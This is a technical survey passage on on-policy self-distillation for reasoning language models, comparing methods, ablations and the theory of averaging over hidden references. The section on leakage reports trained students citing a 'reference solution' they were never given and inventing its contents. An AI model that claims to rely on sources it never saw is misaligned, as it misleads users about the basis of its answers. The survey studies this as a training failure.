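HSD beat the best alternative by 1.5 to 3.1 points on these tests and by 2 to 3 points on recent programming problems, but it had no advantage on an easier coding benchmark. Each HSD training step took 24 seconds for the smaller model, compared with 21 for OPSD and 11 for GRPO.

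Worked solutions did slightly worse than bare answers, although they contain far more information. Li and colleagues attribute this to a lack of shared text, since the reference solution and the failed attempt diverged at the first token in 87% of cases. Their explanation for the large gains on AIME is less convincing. They cite its short answers and a success rate close to the one that maximizes coverage, but the models trained on other problems, and the answers and success rates of those problems should matter instead.

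### Which successful attempt to show

*Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Tan and Hong, 2026) adds a second loss to GRPO. Its method, SSOPD, gives a frozen teacher the shortest correct rollout in the group and trains the student to match the teacher's predictions over the opening tokens of the longest incorrect one. The extra loss has the most weight when half the rollouts are correct, and none when all are correct or all are incorrect.

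The preference for short solutions comes from assuming a random deadline, which an attempt of L tokens meets with probability γᴸ, where γ is slightly less than 1. If success means giving a correct response before the deadline, the derivation that gave π+ gives a policy that favours short correct responses. With γ = 0.999, a correct response of 1,000 tokens has a weight of 0.37 and one of 2,000 tokens has 0.14. The shortest correct rollout has the highest weight, so SSOPD uses it to represent the whole distribution. As γ approaches 1, the preference for brevity disappears and the target becomes π+.

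Tan and Hong tested the method on the three competitions that Zhao and colleagues used, again in thinking mode:

| Qwen3 model | GRPO | SSOPD | OPSD with worked solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 37.7 | 38.3 | 43.4 |
| 4 billion | 62.7 | 63.0 | 63.6 |
| 8 billion | 64.0 | 65.6 | 64.8 |

The student's own successes replaced worked solutions well only in the largest model. In the smallest model, they closed little of the gap between GRPO and OPSD, perhaps because that model's correct attempts are less reliable. The GRPO and OPSD averages match the peak scores that Zhao and colleagues reported, so the comparison probably combines separate experiments, and a difference of 0.3 points means little.

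These results do not test the length rule, because Tan and Hong's ablation varied only the weight of the extra loss. Li and colleagues compared ways of choosing a peer for HSD and found that a random choice worked clearly better than the shortest peer, and about as well as the one the model found most probable. Their models wrote much shorter responses, so the length rule may still help in thinking mode, where a correct attempt can contain thousands of tokens of detours. But a random choice has a theoretical advantage, because the peer remains an exact sample from π+.

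A successful attempt can also make a poor reference. Cai, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *H²SD*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on three kinds of logic puzzle and varied what the teacher read when it scored failed attempts. The student matched the teacher under reverse KL on those attempts. The table gives the accuracy after training, in percent:

| Text in the teacher's prompt | Sudoku | Calcudoku | Arrow Maze |
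|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, for comparison | 19.3 | 35.2 | 15.6 |
| Final answer | 20.9 | 41.3 | 16.4 |
| Successful attempt from the same group | 46.4 | 22.7 | 19.6 |
| Key steps and answer from a stronger model | 62.5 | 44.0 | 24.2 |

Showing the teacher a completed Sudoku grid added less than two points, even though a grid has far more possible values than a three-digit number. This is further evidence that the amount of information in the answer is not the main constraint. Showing the teacher a successful attempt helped far more on Sudoku, but on Calcudoku, a grid puzzle with arithmetic constraints, doing so left the model more than 12 points worse than before training.

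Coverage explains some of the advantage of the stronger model's text on Sudoku. At the start of training, 55.5% of the groups contained no correct attempt. When successful attempts served as the reference, training fell back on GRPO for these groups, so the model learned nothing from them. Coverage does not explain the loss on Calcudoku, where GRPO alone reached 40.0%.

The instruction that accompanies an attempt can matter as much as the attempt. When the student succeeds, H²SD shows the teacher that attempt and asks it to rephrase the solution. The teacher never writes the rephrasing and only scores the original tokens, but the request changes those scores. Adding the request raised Sudoku accuracy from 27.5% to 55.0% in a version that used the scores only to strengthen or weaken GRPO's credit, never to reverse it. Adding it lowered Calcudoku accuracy from 42.5% to 28.7% in a version where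 the student matched the teacher's predictions on every attempt. On Sudoku, the matching version also made the model's predictions much less varied.

### Showing less of a worked solution

Worked solutions avoid the coverage problem, but each shows only one approach and may include more detail than the student needs. Three methods reduce this detail.

The first hides random parts of the solution in several copies of the prompt and averages the teacher's predictions, as described earlier. Saadi and Wang prove that a plain average of the probabilities is the right way to combine them under forward KL. Let T_M be the teacher's distribution when the mask M hides part of the solution, let T̄ be its average over masks, and let S be the student's distribution. Then

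E[KL(T_M ‖ S)] = E[KL(T_M ‖ T̄)] + KL(T̄ ‖ S).

The student affects only the last term, which is zero when S equals T̄. If two masked copies give a step probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the student does best by giving it their average, 0.6. The same identity explains why copied peers average to π+ at a shared prefix, although that average is over many successful attempts rather than pieces of one solution.

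The identity also implies that training on one masked copy per step has the same long-run target as training on four, but with more noise. On a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the average score was 40.1% with the full solution, 40.3% with one masked copy and 41.2% with four. Most of the improvement therefore came from averaging, and should reflect steadier updates or chance. On an 8-billion-parameter model, the entropy of the teacher's predictions was 0.33 nats with averaging and 0.34 without, so the improvement didn't come from making the teacher less certain. Across four models, the method beat full-solution OPSD by 0.5 to 1.3 points. On the 7-billion-parameter model, it added ten minutes to a training run of about an hour and a half.

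Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Teacher Exposure for Self-Distillation in LLM Reasoning*, show the teacher only the first part of the reasoning, but always include the final answer. The more of the reasoning the teacher saw, the more its predictions differed from the student's. On a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, training worked best with the full reasoning for problems the student found easy, half for medium ones and the least for hard ones. Han and colleagues infer that a full solution to a hard problem is too far beyond the student's ability for the student to learn from it.

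Their method, ATESD, adjusts the amount during training. A small network reads six statistics, such as the recent loss and the student's confidence, and outputs a probability distribution over how much of the reasoning to show. The program draws a fraction from it and uses that fraction for several updates. It then rewards the network according to how much the student's loss falls over the next 20 updates and how well the teacher still predicts the reference solution. On the 2024 AIME, the four approaches scored as follows:

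| How much reasoning the teacher sees | Avg@12 |
|---|---|
| All of it | 57.20 |
| Always half, the best fixed amount | 57.44 |
| A random amount | 54.94 |
| An amount chosen by the trained network | 59.17 |

The scores for the full solution and half of it differ by 0.24 points, less than one correct response in a 360-response test run, so the best fixed amount is effectively no better than the full solution. The gain comes from adapting the amount, and it depends on how the program trains the network. When the reward was based only on the next update, the score fell to 52.22%. Over three competitions, ATESD improved on the published OPSD scores by 0.95, 2.05 and 2.33 points for the models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Both methods' scores come from their best checkpoints.

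One can also describe a solution in more general terms instead of cutting it short. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, had a large model turn each of 29,434 solutions into three hints of decreasing detail, none of which was supposed to reveal the answer. One problem is to order 2³⁰⁰⁹, 3²⁰⁰⁶ and 5¹⁰⁰³. The full solution rewrites them as 8¹⁰⁰³, 9¹⁰⁰³ and 5¹⁰⁰³ and compares the bases. The first hint gives the strategy, which is to use the power-of-a-power rule to write all the terms with a common exponent. The second gives only a way of looking at the problem, which is to put the terms in a form where just one thing varies. The third gives the category, an elementary algebra problem about ordering exponential terms.

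They trained a separate student on each kind of text and on bare answers. The table shows each student's average over three competitions, using the best checkpoint for each competition:

| Text in the teacher's prompt | Average length in tokens | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, for comparison | – | 35.9 | 60.3 | 62.1 |
| Full solution | 657 | 43.9 | 63.4 | 66.7 |
| Named strategy | 39 | 40.8 | 64.1 | 68.2 |
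| Way of looking at the problem | 25 | 42.8 | 64.8 | 66.9 |
| Problem category | 18 | 43.6 | 64.6 | 67.2 |
| Final answer | 7 | 42.1 | 63.6 | 66.8 |

The best hints beat the full solution by 1.4 points with the 4-billion-parameter model and by 1.6 points with the largest. Tian and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds for the full solution and the two most general hints. At both sizes, the hints kept an average lead of about 0.2 to 1.7 points, depending on how checkpoints were selected. They did not repeat the runs for the named strategy, which has the largest single lead in the table.

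Bare answers did as well as full solutions with the two larger models, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a short answer gives the teacher too little useful information. Students also improved by 4.3 to 7.7 points when the teacher was given the problem's category instead of a solution. The category follows from the problem, which the student also sees, so a Bayesian reader would learn nothing from it and every token score would be zero. Some of the improvement must therefore come from something other than information about the solution, such as the wording of the teacher's prompt or the teacher's use of thinking mode, which was switched off for the student during training.

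The size of the disagreement between teacher and student was also a poor predictor of how well the student would do. The full solution moved the teacher's initial predictions furthest from the student's at every model size, but it produced the best student only at the smallest size. This also counts against Han and colleagues' explanation that full solutions are harmful because weak students cannot absorb them. If that were right, the smallest model should have gained most from seeing less. In both studies it gained least, and in Tian and colleagues' main comparison it did best with the full solution. A small model may need the worked steps because, as the teacher, it cannot fill them in from a hint.

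### When the student is in a different state

An agent that uses tools changes its surroundings as it works, so a step from a correct solution can stop making sense. *When Privileged Guidance Misaligns* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online shop. The reference solution goes from the search results to product A and buys it. The student has opened product B by mistake and correctly goes back to the search results. The reference contains no such step, so a teacher that has read it may give the student's action a low score. π+ would not make this error, because it depends on what the student can still achieve from its current page.

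They tested for the effect in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, using actions that had moved successful attempts forward. When the student's situation matched a point in the reference and its action agreed with the next step there, the reference raised the average log-probability of the action's tokens by 0.017. When no point in the reference applied, the reference lowered that average by 0.052. Both effects are small, but the second has the wrong sign, and the difference between them is larger than sampling error would explain.

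The resulting method checks at each turn whether the reference fits the current state before using it. For household tasks, the program records where the agent is, what it is holding, and the location and condition of relevant objects. It then searches for the latest point in the reference whose requirements match that record and whose next action is currently available. If it finds one, the teacher gets the reference, a summary of the current state, and the matching action. Otherwise, only GRPO trains that turn. The student uses none of this information after training.

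With matching, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached a success rate of 86.5% in ALFWorld, up from 74.6% when the reference was shown at every turn. GRPO alone reached 71.7%. The gain from matching was 3.6 points for a 4-billion-parameter model. On a tool-use benchmark, the main score barely changed, from 43.6% to 44.0%. The trained model did better on some unfamiliar tool tasks but worse on others, including those with long contexts.

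The ablation that best isolates the matching kept the teacher's prompt fixed and changed only which turns the student learned from:

| Turns on which the student matched the teacher | Average share of turns | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 74.6% |
| Those that fit the reference | 15% | 83.6% |
| A random selection of similar size | 17% | 72.3% |
| Those that did not fit | 82% | 75.0% |

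Training on a random selection of turns scored 11 points lower than training on the matching ones, so using fewer turns was not enough to help. Training only on the turns that did not match still did slightly better than GRPO, but adding them to the matching turns lowered the score by nine points. The remaining improvement, from 83.6% to 86.5%, came from telling the teacher both where the student was and which action came next. Either one alone gave no improvement.

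This check works because a short list of facts determines which actions make sense in a household simulation or a shop. Liu and colleagues note that such rules are harder to write for free-form dialogue. They are also hard to write for a mathematical derivation, because a student can reach the same intermediate result in different notation, or by a route on which the reference's next step would be wrong.

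## What a student can learn from a teacher whose context it cannot see

After training, the student has only the problem and the text it has written so far, while its teacher also had a reference. Teachers with different references may predict very different next tokens at the same prefix, but the student can output only one distribution there. At best it learns an average of the teachers' distributions, and the kind of average depends on the direction of the KL divergence.

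### Two kinds of average

Suppose that, for a fixed prefix, the teacher could have seen any of several references. Let T_r be its next-token distribution with reference r, let S be the student's, and let E denote the average over references. Under forward KL, the best student is the arithmetic mean, T̄(v) = E[T_r(v)], because the expected loss equals KL(T̄ ‖ S) plus a term that does not depend on S. The same reasoning applies to partly hidden copies of one solution.

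Under reverse KL, the expected loss is

Σ S(v) · (log S(v) − E[log T_r(v)]),

where the sum runs over all tokens v, so the average applies to the logarithms. Let G(v) = exp(E[log T_r(v)]) / C, where C makes the probabilities add up to one. The loss then equals KL(S ‖ G) − log C, which is smallest when S equals G, the normalised geometric mean of the teachers. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2026) identify this mean as the target of on-policy self-distillation in *The Many Faces of On-Policy Distillation*. The reverse-KL penalty that Penaloza and colleagues used pulls the student toward the same mean.

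Suppose there are three possible next steps and two equally likely references, each of which makes the teacher favour a different step:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Lowest average loss, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher with the first reference | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | – |
| Teacher with the second reference | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.05 | – |
| Best student under forward KL | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.05 | 0.46 |
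| Best student under reverse KL | 0.447 | 0.447 | 0.105 | 0.75 |

Both teachers give step 3 a probability of 5%, but reverse KL more than doubles it. The geometric mean is low for any step that either teacher gives a very low probability, so rescaling the means to sum to 1 raises the probabilities of the other steps. Suppose the teachers' probabilities were (0.9, 0.099, 0.001) and (0.001, 0.099, 0.9). Forward KL would leave the middle step at 9.9%, but the reverse-KL student would choose it 62% of the time.

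The average of several teachers can still be a good policy. Feng, Feng and Chen (2026) prove in *PAST* that following the teachers' arithmetic mean at one step improves success by the average of the gains from following each teacher. In the running example with steps A, B and C, the model succeeds with probability 0.36, and a teacher whose reference opens with B raises this by 0.13. A teacher that gives C a probability of 0.90 and the others 0.05 each raises it by 0.49, and one that favours A in the same way lowers it by 0.11. If the three references are equally likely, the student learns to choose among the steps almost evenly, which retains nothing about which reference the teacher saw but still raises its success probability by 0.17, the average of the three changes.

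### A loss that cannot reach zero

Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, state the cost of the hidden reference as a theorem about the forward-KL loss:

L = L\* + I(token; reference | problem, prefix).

The ideal loss L\* is KL(T̄ ‖ S), the distance from the average teacher to the student. The part of the loss that the student cannot change is the average of KL(T_r ‖ T̄), which is by definition the mutual information between the teacher's next token and the reference. In the example it is 0.46 nats, out of a maximum of 0.69 for two equally likely references. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) derives the same lower bound on the loss and also shows that the best student is at least as uncertain as its teachers are on average. In the example, the best student's entropy is 0.86 nats, compared with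 0.39 for each teacher.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the objective is "ill-posed". In their experiments, the divergence between teacher and student fell steadily when the teacher was a different model that saw the same input. In self-distillation, it dropped for a few steps and then stayed close to its starting level.

The theorem explains such a plateau, but not why a student would get worse. The mutual information does not depend on the student, so it contributes nothing to the expected gradient, as Yang and colleagues show. On average, training pushes the student toward T̄ exactly as the ideal loss would. Ordinary language-model training also has a loss floor, because text is not perfectly predictable, but it still works. If self-distillation does harm, the cause must be something other than the mutual information term.

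### Students that cite a solution they never saw

Yang and colleagues did observe harm. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that handles images as well as text, then gave it problems without references. In one answer, the trained model calculated two averages but then wrote that "the reference solution says 'No'" and expressed doubt about its result, although its prompt contained no reference solution. Such leakage became more frequent throughout 100 training steps, while accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 and then fell.

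Du, Xie and colleagues (2026) saw the same thing with text-only mathematics in *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher*. Their students wrote phrases such as "the given solution" when they had been given only the question. With a full solution in its prompt, a 4-billion-parameter teacher solved 95.9% of training problems at least once in eight attempts, up from 76.4% without it. But this teacher's student scored 56% on the 2025 AIME, compared with a baseline of 66%. The difference is three questions out of thirty, so the leaked phrases are better evidence than the scores.

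Yang and colleagues blame noise in the individual updates. Each update uses one reference, so its gradient is the ideal gradient plus a deviation specific to that reference. Suppose the student in the example has reached the mean (0.475, 0.475, 0.05). An update with the first reference pushes the logit of step 1 up by 0.425 and the logit of step 2 down by the same amount, and an update with the second reference does the reverse. These deviations average to zero but do not shrink, so they dominate once the student is near the mean. Yang and colleagues argue that they then accumulate and build false associations between problems and references.

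Noise with no preferred direction seems too weak to explain a steady rise in leakage. Larger batches or smaller steps would average it out. (In their main comparison, self-distillation had a learning rate ten times that of GRPO, which makes the noise matter more.)

The theorem treats the reference as random, but a typical dataset has only one solution per problem, and a fixed reference would give the deviations a direction. A student that memorised the problem-solution pairs could push its training loss below the supposed floor without learning anything that helps with new problems. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a fixed reference can encourage overfitting on small datasets. But Yang and colleagues drew batches of 256 from about 123,000 problems. If the leakage runs used the same batches, accuracy began to fall after about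 5,000 problems, when few if any had come up twice, so memorisation can't explain the fall.

A simpler explanation is that the teachers all tend to mention the solution in their prompt, whichever solution it is. The average teacher therefore has this tendency too, and the ideal gradient teaches it to the student. The example output fits this explanation, since the student has learned to appeal to a reference and invents its contents. Du and colleagues found more direct evidence by giving the teacher an outline of the solution and letting it continue from tokens where its predictions differed strongly from the student's. Within 16 tokens, they counted 507 explicit mentions of the outline and 64 recognisable attempts at correction.

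The shared habit is also consistent with a comparison of three training targets. The student leaked most when it trained only on the teacher's most probable token, less when it trained on the full distribution, and least when the loss covered only the student's own most probable token. Yang and colleagues explain leakage by the number of vocabulary entries through which the reference can influence an update, but by that measure training on the full distribution should have caused the most leakage. If the teacher would begin a phrase about the reference with probability 0.6, training on its top token teaches the student to begin it every time rather than 60% of the time.

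Yang and colleagues use a live teacher in their formulation. Such a teacher could reinforce the habit, as it does other drift, but they argue that freezing the teacher would not remove the leakage.

### Letting the verifier set the direction

Their remedy, RLSD, keeps GRPO's credit for each rollout and uses the teacher only to divide it among the tokens. The name combines self-distillation with RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For a rollout with advantage A, a token with score s gets the weight

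w = exp(sign(A) · s),

limited to between 0.8 and 1.2. Its credit is then

A · ((1 − λ) + λ · w),

where λ starts at 0.5 and falls to zero over the first 50 steps. In a correct rollout, tokens that the teacher favours get more credit. In an incorrect one, they get less blame. Because the weight is always positive, the teacher can never turn a reward into a penalty or the reverse.

If two of eight rollouts succeeded, every token in the failed attempt at the derivative has an advantage of −0.58. The mistaken plus sign has a score of −1.6, which gives it a weight of 5, capped at 1.2. Its credit at the start of training is therefore −0.64, compared with −0.52 for a token that the teacher strongly favours.

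The method needs one extra pass over each rollout, and the teacher sees only the final answer. Yang and colleagues tested it on five benchmarks that combine images with reasoning. The table shows accuracy in percent, with two of the five listed separately:

| Training method | Average of five | MathVision | ZeroBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5 | 47.4 | 19.8 |
| GRPO | 53.9 | 48.8 | 22.6 |
| OPSD with worked solutions | 52.5 | 47.5 | 21.1 |
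| SDPO | 52.7 | 47.3 | 25.2 |
| GRPO with an added OPSD loss | 52.9 | 48.5 | 22.2 |
| RLSD | 56.2 | 52.7 | 24.9 |

RLSD at 200 steps also beat GRPO at 400. The size of the gain is surprising, because the teacher changes any token's credit by at most 10% at the start and not at all after step 50, when RLSD becomes plain GRPO. Early updates may matter a great deal, but chance could account for part of the 2.3-point lead over GRPO, since Yang and colleagues tested a single model and call their experiments limited.

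They also offer a proof that the reference cannot affect the direction of an update in RLSD, and *DemoPSD* (2026) repeats that the method avoids leakage entirely. The reference cannot change the sign of any token's credit, but it can change how large each token's credit is relative to the others. Because an update sums the contributions of all the tokens, this changes its overall direction. Leakage should still be rare, because a student that never mentions a reference never gets credit for doing so.

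RLSD gains this safety by giving up much of what made a known solution attractive. Like GRPO, it learns nothing from problems on which every rollout fails. It also never raises the probability of a step that the student did not write, such as the missing bracket in the derivative. The correct line f′(x) = 6x + 2 in the failed attempt is still penalized, though slightly less than before, because correcting the direction step by step would require relying on the teacher's sign.

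Hossain and colleagues use the verifier to choose where the student imitates the teacher. They cut off rollouts of a 1.7-billion-parameter model partway and let the model continue, with and without the reference. The reference raised the success rate from 37% to 77% on rollouts that had ended in failure, but only from 95% to 99% on correct ones. They infer that most of the teacher's advantage on failed attempts comes from information the student will not have, so their method, OASIS, trains only on the shortest correct rollout. In OASIS, the teacher's context is another of the student's attempts, usually an unsuccessful one.

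OASIS raised the average score over three competitions by 3.2 to 3.8 points at each of three model sizes, while OPSD's gain fell from 3.05 points for the smallest model to 0.14 for the largest. But OASIS sampled 512 rollouts per step, compared with 32 for OPSD. The improvement may also have little to do with hidden information. At the smallest size, 62% of OPSD's training rollouts hit the length limit before reaching an answer, while OASIS trained almost entirely on finished rollouts.

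### Experts who know more than the learner

Researchers in imitation learning had already studied this problem in robots and self-driving cars, where the expert often sees more than the learner. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, illustrate it with a game that has five levers, one of which is correct for a whole episode. The expert knows which one. The learner gets only unreliable feedback after each pull, and its policy is an average of the experts it might be imitating:

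π(a|h) = Σ P(c|h) · π_E(a|c),

where the sum runs over the possible correct levers c, h is the history so far, and π_E is the expert's policy. At first the learner pulls levers at random. As feedback accumulates, the weights P(c|h) shift to the correct lever, and eventually the learner plays as well as the expert. Averaging therefore costs something only until the history reveals what was hidden.

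This worked for on-policy learners whenever the feedback carried any information. Learners trained on recordings of the expert often failed. In a recording, the expert's first pull is strong evidence about the correct lever, so these learners also treated their own random first pull as evidence and kept repeating it. In one setting, they were right only a fifth of the time, even after 2,000 steps. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) extends the analysis to hidden information that changes during an episode.

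A student working on a mathematics problem gets no outside feedback of this kind. It also writes its attempt without having seen the reference, so the attempt gives no evidence of which reference the teacher saw, and the weights in the average never change. In the worst case, the student learns nothing. Suppose a response consists of two tokens and is correct if they match, and the reference is equally likely to be AA or BB. A teacher that copies its reference always succeeds. But if it predicts the reference's token at each position regardless of what the student has written, the average is always half A and half B, and the student succeeds half the time, as it would by guessing. Feng and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a teacher that can see the student's whole attempt. For a response of T tokens, the teacher always succeeds, while the student's success rate is 2^(1−T),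 or one in 512 at ten tokens, and training leaves it unchanged.

In the two-token example, the student would do better training on the teacher's text than on its own, the opposite of the result with the levers. It would learn that A follows A and B follows B, and would always succeed. The conflict should be milder with real teachers, which tend to continue the approach the text has already taken.

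Mathematics also differs from the lever game in that the problem determines the answer, so the student lacks the work needed to find it more than it lacks information. Robert and Qader take from robotics the rule that privileged information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from what it perceives at test time, and harmful if the student has to memorise or presuppose it. A derivation that the student could carry out itself passes this test, but a number that the teacher copies from its prompt before the student has done the calculation does not. Across many similar problems, predictions of such numbers average out to a spread of guesses, whereas "differentiate first, then substitute" is the same advice every time, so averaging preserves it.

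Teachers do depend on the supplied text in this way. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) gave three sizes of Qwen3 model the solutions to problems that each model had failed in all 12 attempts. The largest model's success rate rose from zero to 58.6%. But in a blind audit of the improved answers, only 45.7% were self-contained, and a third closely reproduced the supplied solution. On another set of problems, 87.5% were self-contained, so the dependence may be greatest on the hardest problems.

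Zhu and colleagues tested self-distillation with both shared and problem-specific context. It worked when every example had the same hidden text, such as a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model) or a preferred style, and it learned faster than GRPO on two benchmarks of character and emotion. With shared text, the teacher is always the same, so the mutual information is zero and averaging loses nothing. On mathematics, where each problem has its own answer, self-distillation failed in every setting they tried. *The Many Faces of On-Policy Distillation* attributes this to the student learning an average that lacks the information the student needs at test time.

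Zhao and colleagues, among others, measured gains on mathematics with worked solutions, so the failure there is not universal. The averaging argument allows for such gains if the predictions of teachers with different references share something useful, such as how to begin a problem or when to check a result.

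## Whether the teacher's token scores track success

If a model with a solution in its prompt resembled π+, its token scores would be positive for steps that raise the chance of success and negative for steps that lower it. The teacher's ability to solve the problem does not show that its scores follow this pattern. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* compared 16 kinds of privileged context on three agent benchmarks. How much a context helped the teacher succeed did not reliably predict how well the student did after training, because leaked information can help the teacher without reaching the student.

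### Telling correct attempts from incorrect ones

The simplest test is whether correct rollouts have higher average token scores than incorrect ones. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen correct rollout scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5. If two correct rollouts average 0.03 and −0.01, and two incorrect ones average 0.01 and −0.04, the correct rollout scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

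The ideal teacher would reach 1, because its scores add up to −log Z, a positive number, on every correct rollout and to minus infinity on every incorrect one. A much cruder score should still beat chance. Suppose that, at every prefix, the score minus its average over the student's choices equals the advantage times some positive factor. Then the covariance between a rollout's total and its success is the expected sum of each factor times the squared advantage, which cannot be negative. Correct rollouts therefore have higher totals on average, even if the factors vary widely between prefixes.

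Nguyen and colleagues ran this test on two quite different systems. On AIME 2025 they used gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. A stronger model read each rollout along with the reference solution and the verifier's mark, then wrote one helpful explanation and one plausible but wrong one. A token's score was its log probability with the helpful explanation in the prompt minus its log probability with the wrong one. On biology questions they trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with SDPO, and the teacher's prompt contained only "The correct answer is" followed by the answer.

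| | AIME 2025 | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the teacher's prompt | Judge-written explanations, one right and one wrong | Correct answer |
| AUC | 0.505 | 0.924 with thinking mode off, 0.813 with it on |
| How training used the score | Added to the verifier's reward | Student matched the teacher |
| Accuracy after training | 24.2% to 33.9%, compared with 64.2% for GRPO | 58.3% (from 31.5%) and 54.3% (from 26.3%) |

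On AIME, the teacher's token scores did not distinguish correct from incorrect rollouts, and after adjusting for response length they slightly favoured incorrect ones (0.474). The inputs contained enough information to tell them apart, since an external judge with the same inputs picked the better of two solutions about 94% of the time. A simpler score that compared the teacher with the student averaged −0.033 per token on correct rollouts and −0.050 on incorrect ones. With π+ as the teacher, only the incorrect rollouts would average below zero.

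All five ways of adding the scores to the reward did at least 30 points worse than GRPO alone. Random scores would mostly slow learning, so a loss of this size suggests that these scores pushed the models consistently toward something other than success. In a separate analysis, the tenth of tokens where the model was least certain received 57% to 71% of the total absolute token credit. Training with the scores also made some of the models less certain and moved them further from their starting points. But penalizing this drift in two versions kept both uncertainty and distance from the start near GRPO's levels without improving accuracy, so drift cannot fully explain the loss.

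The contrast with biology is striking, but it does not isolate a cause, since the models, tasks, contexts and losses all differ. The high AUC may also be a poor measure of reasoning, because the questions are multiple-choice and a teacher that knows the correct letter will favour any rollout that ends with it, however the student got there. When Nguyen and colleagues subtracted the average score over the student's choices at each prefix, the AUC fell to 0.751 and 0.626. The test takes little compute, and they regard it as necessary but not sufficient, which seems right.

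The judge-written explanations raise another problem. The judge had read the rollout that the teacher then scored, so a high score could simply mean that the rollout agrees with a description of itself. No version of the feedback gave a stable result. Feedback written for the same rollout gave an AUC of 0.588. Feedback borrowed from another attempt at the same problem gave an AUC of 0.512 for one kind of text and 0.416 for another, and the second rose to 0.587 when only attempts at the same problem were compared.

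A teacher with a worked solution might do better than one with these explanations. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* tested this with rollouts from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on logic puzzles and two levels of mathematics. It used two sizes of teacher and measured both the token score and the KL divergence, giving twelve comparisons between attempts at the same problem. All twelve confidence intervals included chance, an AUC of 0.5. Pooling different problems moved some AUCs away from 0.5, but it did the same for controls without useful content. Pooled figures can reflect the length and difficulty of the problems, so comparisons within a problem are more informative.

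### Comparing updates with the direction of success

An average over a rollout can hide good advice at a few tokens. Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, estimated the success values that the earlier tests avoided. For each question they sampled 200 rollouts, followed by 45,000 to 200,000 continuations from selected prefixes, mostly where teacher and student disagreed. This yielded the direction in which a small update would raise success fastest. It pushes the logit of token y in proportion to

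π(y|h) · (V(hy) − V(h)).

The reverse-KL update has the same form, with the token score plus the reverse KL in place of the difference V(hy) − V(h). The cosine similarity between the two directions is 1 when they are the same, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite.

In the running example, π+ has a cosine of 0.99 with the ideal update. The teacher whose reference opens with B has a cosine of 0.82, even though it pushes the student away from C, the best step. The student rarely chooses C, so C has little weight in either update. A teacher can therefore suppress good but unusual steps and still have a high cosine.

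Measured cosines were far from these values. Armandpour and colleagues studied Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. They compared five self-teachers, which saw different demonstrations, and three larger models that saw none. The table gives averages over all eight teachers. The weighted columns count prefixes more heavily where the choice of token matters more for success.

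| Student and task | Correct rollouts | Incorrect rollouts | Correct, weighted | Incorrect, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, BoolQ | 0.011 | 0.044 | 0.046 | 0.110 |
| 1.7B, BoolQ | 0.001 | 0.058 | 0.010 | 0.093 |
| 0.6B, MMLU | 0.009 | 0.048 | 0.021 | 0.118 |
| 1.7B, MMLU | 0.012 | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.098 |

When only two tokens are plausible, each update raises one logit and lowers the other by the same amount, so the cosine between the updates is either 1 or −1. An average of 0.03 would then mean that the teacher's update was in the right direction about 51.5% of the time. The individual cosines had a standard deviation of 0.83 to 0.91 on BoolQ, which suggests that most prefixes are close to this case.

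Noise probably accounts for part of the shortfall. An estimate of success can have a standard error of 0.11 with 20 continuations and 0.05 with 100. Most tokens change the chance of success by less than that, so the estimated ideal direction must often be wrong, and even π+ would score well below 0.99 on this test. The three larger models scored only between 0.000 and 0.053, even though distillation from larger models is known to work, so the comparisons within the table are more trustworthy than the absolute values.

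The clearest of them is that guidance was better on incorrect rollouts. On a correct rollout the student is already succeeding, so there is less to gain at each token, and the remaining differences in the teacher's token scores are mostly noise. This does not necessarily contradict Hossain and colleagues, who train only on correct rollouts because they worried that a student cannot learn guidance that depends on a hidden solution. The cosine measures only whether the guidance points in the right direction, not whether the student can learn it.

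The best context varied. On BoolQ, a summarised solution gave the 1.7-billion-parameter student a cosine of 0.050, compared with 0.028 for the full text, though the confidence intervals overlap. Adding an incorrect attempt to the correct one lowered the average in all four settings, but the combination was the best context for two of four AIME questions. Armandpour and colleagues suggest that a wrong example helps on harder problems. Four questions are too few to settle this, but the larger student solved one of the two questions where the combination worked best 56% of the time, and a summarised solution worked best on a question that student solved only 34% of the time.

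Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, compared gradients over all the model's parameters instead of at one token. They proved that if the teacher were the regularised optimum that Shenfeld and colleagues assumed, the policy gradient and the distillation gradient would point the same way, under either direction of KL. They also tested a related consequence, that training on one set of mathematics problems should point toward higher reward on others. They used recent competition problems as the second set and estimated the direction of higher reward with GRPO.

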